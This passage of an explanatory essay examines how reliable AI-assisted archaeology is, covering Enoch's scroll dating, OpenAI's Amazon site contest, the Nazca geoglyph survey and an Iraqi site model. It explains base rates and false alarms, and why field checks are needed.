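Lawrence Schiffman, a professor of Hebrew and Judaic studies, told CNN that it is not yet clear whether the method gives reliable dates for scrolls without radiocarbon results. Brent Seales, a computer scientist, called the approach rigorous despite the small samples, but thought it might be premature to replace radiocarbon with AI. Yonatan Adler, an archaeologist, defended the study in Bible History Daily, arguing that scholars shouldn't reject the new dates merely because they conflict with what they have always believed.

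Popović and colleagues address the objection that Enoch simply reproduces the radiocarbon dates it was trained on. They point to the leave-one-out test, in which Enoch dated each manuscript after being trained on the other 23, and its estimate could have fallen anywhere from 300 BCE to 200 CE. This is a good answer to the objection that Enoch memorised individual dates, but it doesn't address errors that all the radiocarbon dates share, because the dates of the other 23 manuscripts would contain the same errors.

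Enoch dates 11Q5, a scroll of psalms, to after 100 CE, but many historians think people hid the scrolls in the Qumran caves before the summer of 68 CE. The team deliberately did not limit Enoch to dates before then, partly because the radiocarbon result for this scroll also allowed a later date. Either the usual account is wrong for this scroll or Enoch's date is at least 32 years too late.

No independent test of Enoch seems to have appeared since. The team successfully tested its method on medieval charters with known dates, but that can't validate the radiocarbon dates or the analysis of Hebrew and Aramaic script. In 2026, Popović began a five-year project that will analyse about 250 samples of parchment, papyrus and ink, according to Green Prophet's *AI will crack the codes from the Dead Sea Scrolls* (2026). The project's main aim is to find out where people made the scrolls, not to test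 Enoch.

Enoch's dates for the 135 scrolls are public, so researchers could radiocarbon-date some of them and count how often the results agree with Enoch's ranges. Each test would destroy about seven milligrams of a scroll, and Popović hopes Enoch will make such losses unnecessary.

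## Archaeological sites proposed by image analysis

Archaeologists can often check a proposed site by going there, whereas researchers can rarely check one of Enoch's dates against a known one. In Peru's Nazca desert, archaeologists visited about 340 places selected from an AI model's suggestions and reported 303 new ground drawings, 178 of which the model had individually proposed. The winners of the OpenAI to Z Challenge, a contest to find unknown sites in the Amazon, proposed 67 areas, but nobody appears to have published a field check of any of them.

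### What the Amazon contest required

OpenAI (2025) announced the contest in May 2025, with $400,000 in prizes. Entrants had about six weeks to search the Amazon's roughly six million square kilometres with the help of the company's models. They could use satellite images, colonial diaries, published surveys and lidar, a laser scan that can measure the ground beneath trees.

Each entry had to list at least two public sources. Judges awarded up to 20 points each for depth of evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation. No points depended on whether a site existed, and six weeks would have been too short to find out. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* (2025) lists, as an optional step, a program that finds five "anomaly" locations and returns the same five, to within 50 metres, when run again. This tests consistency but not accuracy, because a program can return the same natural mound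 every time.

OpenAI's contest materials refer sometimes to possible sites and sometimes to discoveries. On the contest page, OpenAI asks for "possible sites" and, in the same sentence, for "irrefutable evidence". One checkpoint is titled "New Site Discovery". Some entrants used similar language. *Comprehensive AI-Powered Analysis of Previously Unknown Archaeological Sites* (2025) describes a computer analysis of ten locations that took two to four hours. Such an analysis can't establish that any of the locations is an archaeological site.

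OpenAI also told entrants that the challenge "may not present any right or wrong answer". That is true of a site's meaning, but each location either has ancient remains or doesn't, even though the contest had no answer key.

### The winners' 67 patches

The winning team, Black Bean, was more careful. *Where should archaeologists dig next?* (Ravindranath, 2025) reports that the team's three members identified 67 patches of about a square mile each that they "think could contain" ancient sites. They trained models on lidar, satellite and elevation data, then used GPT-4o to learn the pattern of known sites and compare it with unexplored areas. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that the winners "can tell" archaeologists where to dig.

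The judges, who included the archaeologists Sarah Parcak and Chris Fisher, said they chose Black Bean because its approach was easy to replicate and combined public datasets creatively. Parcak thought the team could "just about submit" its overviews to a scientific journal. These are judgements of the method, and a team using a sound method can still propose sites that contain no archaeological remains.

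Yao Zhao, a member of the team, argued that the results made sense because many of the patches lie near water, where ancient people tended to settle. But if archaeologists have mostly surveyed riverbanks, the known sites will be near rivers too, and a model trained on them will favour rivers even if people also lived elsewhere. The known sites may be unrepresentative in other ways. In southwestern Amazonia, lidar has revealed far more embanked enclosures without ditches than researchers expected. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* explains that such enclosures are hard to see in satellite images. A low score from a model trained on more visible kinds of earthwork is therefore weak evidence that a place has no sites.

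Ravindranath writes that the rainforest may hide tens of thousands of sites. If there were 20,000, spread evenly, a random square mile would have slightly less than a 1% chance of containing one, and 67 random patches would contain 0.6 sites on average. Sites cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it means Black Bean's list of 67 patches would be useful even if just seven of them held a site. When the team won in August 2025, it had no plans yet to visit the patches.

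### Why most flags are wrong when sites are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when sites are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 tiles on a map hold a site, and that a detector finds 90% of sites and wrongly flags 1% of empty tiles. It flags 9 sites and about 100 empty tiles, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

The share of tiles that hold a site is called the base rate. If the base rate is $b$, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the sites and a share $f$ of the empty tiles, then

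$$P(\text{site} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to the same detector on three different maps.

| Sites in 10,000 tiles | Sites flagged | Empty tiles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 60 | 98% |

A second method can remove most of the false flags if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines the 109 flagged tiles. It would keep about eight of the nine sites but only one of the 100 empty tiles, so about 89% of the remaining flags would be right. But if a natural river terrace looks artificial in both lidar and a satellite photograph, both methods will flag it. OpenAI asked entrants to verify locations with "two independent methods", but the eligibility rule was much weaker. A lidar tile and a paper on Amazonian archaeology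 would have counted as two sources.

Detectors usually give each tile a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the tile holds a site. Suppose that developers train a detector on equal numbers of sites and empty tiles, and that its scores are perfectly calibrated for that mixture. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1. On the map with 10 sites, though, the odds for a tile start at 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a tile with that score are

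$$19 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.019$$

or a probability of about 2%. The detector is sound, but anyone who reads its score as the chance of finding a site will be badly overconfident. A confirmed find requires something more, such as pottery or an earthwork that someone has examined on the ground.

### From 47,000 suggestions to 303 figures

Around 2,000 years ago, people in southern Peru made huge drawings on the desert floor, called geoglyphs. In *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*, Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues (2024) searched mainly for a smaller and fainter kind, typically about 9 metres long. They had few known examples for training, so they started with a model already trained to recognise ordinary images. The model divided aerial photographs into a grid and estimated the probability that each square contained a geoglyph.

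The Jerusalem Post reports that the model made more than 47,000 suggestions. National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* says archaeologists screened these and kept 1,309. The team then inspected the more promising ones on foot and with drones. The Jerusalem Post says the researchers had studied 26% of the proposed areas. If that means 26% of the 1,309, they had studied about 340 candidates, which fits the statement in *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert* that nearly 1,000 still awaited inspection.

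| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions from the model | over 47,000 |
| Candidates that archaeologists kept | 1,309 |
| Candidates inspected in the field | about 340 |
| New figures confirmed | 303 |
| – individually proposed by the model | 178 |
| – part of a group that the model had flagged | 66 |
| – found where the model had predicted nothing | 59 |

If each of the 178 was a separate candidate, about half of the inspected candidates were figures. That rate is high, but the archaeologists had already discarded about 35 of every 36 suggestions. If the uninspected candidates included figures at the same rate, fewer than 700 of the 47,000 suggestions, or about 1.5%, would be figures. The true share could be lower, since the team visited promising places first, or somewhat higher if the archaeologists discarded real figures. Either way, most of the model's suggestions were probably wrong,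 and the search succeeded because people checked them twice, first in photographs and then in the desert.

The 59 figures in the last row show that the model missed some, but not how many it missed in total, because the surveyors mostly visited sites the model had flagged. Marcus Freitag, a co-author, estimates that the model made screening 50 times faster by eliminating 98% of the images. This estimate is based only on the 2% of images left to check, and doesn't account for any drawings missed in the other 98%. Karsten Lambers, an archaeologist at Leiden University, cautions that such a model is more likely to find the "low hanging fruits" than the fainter figures that probably remain.

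Some reports confused these stages, much as reports on Enoch confused agreement with accuracy. The Jerusalem Post writes that the software "generated a list of 303 figures", but the software missed 59 of them. Science Japan says that the team "examined 1,309 locations" and found new lines in 303. A reader would think that archaeologists had visited all 1,309 and that fewer than a quarter held anything. My Modern Met's *303 Newly Discovered Nazca Geoglyphs Depict a Wide Array of Animals* correctly attributes 178 to the AI.

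The Japan Times reports that fieldwork in 2023 and 2024, again at places chosen with AI, added 248 geoglyphs. Yamagata University's *Expo 2025 Osaka, Kansai* (2025) gives a total of 893 figurative geoglyphs. The previous total was 733, so only about 160 of the 248 can be figurative, unless the researchers revised the earlier count. In Ávalos's November 2025 interview, *Peru's Nasca Lines*, Sakai says that "with artificial intelligence" the team has discovered more than 500 figures and has over 600 candidates left. His count seems to combine the 303 and the 248, so it measures what the whole team found with AI's help, not what the model detected.

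A visit can confirm that a drawing exists, but not what it was for. Sakai and colleagues cautiously infer that individuals or small groups "most likely" made and viewed the smaller figures, which lie an average of 43 metres from ancient trails. Sakai told Ávalos that the team is now developing an AI application to interpret the geoglyphs' symbolic and social function. Its interpretations will be much harder to check, because the people who made the drawings left no written explanation.

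### A good test result and eight field visits

*AI-ming backwards* (2025) allows a small comparison between test and field results for a model that looks for ancient sites near Abu Ghraib, Iraq. The model works partly from CORONA images, which American spy satellites took in the 1960s and early 1970s. In the test reported in the paper's published version, the best model found seven of eight sites and wrongly flagged one of 12 empty places, so seven of its eight flags were right.

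The researchers then surveyed eight places that the model had given very high probabilities and confirmed four as sites. With so few cases, the difference between seven and four could easily be due to chance. A 50% success rate in eight visits is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 84%.

A fall was to be expected, however, because sites made up 40% of the test and surely make up far less of the surrounding countryside. If the base rate there were 1% and the model's error rates were the same as in the test, only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The field result was probably better than that because the researchers chose places with very high scores, and experts approved the model's predictions before the survey.

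The four failures aren't necessarily the model's mistakes, because the images are about half a century old and farming or building may since have erased what they show. Of the 81 sites the survey confirmed, the model had identified four, and specialists had identified the other 77 with standard methods of studying the images.

### Are leads enough?

An open search can be worth running even if most of its proposals are wrong. At the 8% success rate in the illustration, archaeologists would make about 12 visits for each site they found, compared with about 1,000 if they chose tiles at random. False alarms do little harm if someone can dismiss them by looking at a photograph, while a site that nobody notices may disappear. Fisher told Ravindranath that archaeologists have "a very limited period of time" to document such places, and he and Parcak think contests let non-experts help. When entries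 use public data, specialists can also repeat the analysis before paying for an expedition. OpenAI apparently expected some follow-up, since first prize includes funding to continue the work with archaeologists, according to a copy of the contest page published by DLINE.

Visits to the Amazon are expensive, and a short one that finds nothing may not rule out a site, which could lie under soil and dense forest. Regattieri (2025) explains in *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative* that Brazilian law also requires approval from IPHAN, the national heritage institute, for any project to locate archaeological material. The Society of Brazilian Archaeology objected that OpenAI's archaeology contest bypassed this process. Brazil's Indigenous ministry demanded that OpenAI halt the contest until it clarified its aims, and critics said the company hadn't consulted Indigenous groups.

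Much of this dispute is about consent and control of data, but part of it is about evidence. Regattieri argues that the contest treated detection as a data problem, separate from fieldwork. She contrasts it with Amazônia Revelada, an IPHAN-approved project in which researchers combine lidar with what local communities know and observe on the ground. People who live near a mound may know whether it is old or was left by a road crew in the 1980s. Such independent checks could remove many false alarms, but entrants working from public files had little access to them.

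Regattieri also complains that the contest replaced professional standards with "leaderboard metrics", but judges scored the entries, and a leaderboard might have provided better evidence. Painter and Kramer (2022) came second in an earlier contest to locate Maya structures in lidar and satellite images, in which entrants could submit predictions for a score. In *Discover the Mysteries of the Maya*, they say they relied more on their own validation than on the leaderboard. This was prudent, because an entrant who keeps adjusting a model to improve its score may fit it to the quirks of one test.

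OpenAI could have held back some recently confirmed Amazonian sites and counted how many each contest entry found. This would have measured how many sites a method misses, but not how many of its new suggestions are false. *Disciplinary Legitimation in Open-Source Code Challenges for Archaeology* (Raina and Filip) analyses how entrants described AI in hundreds of entries, but not whether their proposed sites exist.

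Counting the false alarms requires fieldwork, but searching a sample would be enough to estimate the number. If archaeologists, with permission and local partners, thoroughly searched a random 20 of Black Bean's 67 patches and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that no more than about seven of the 67 hold a site.
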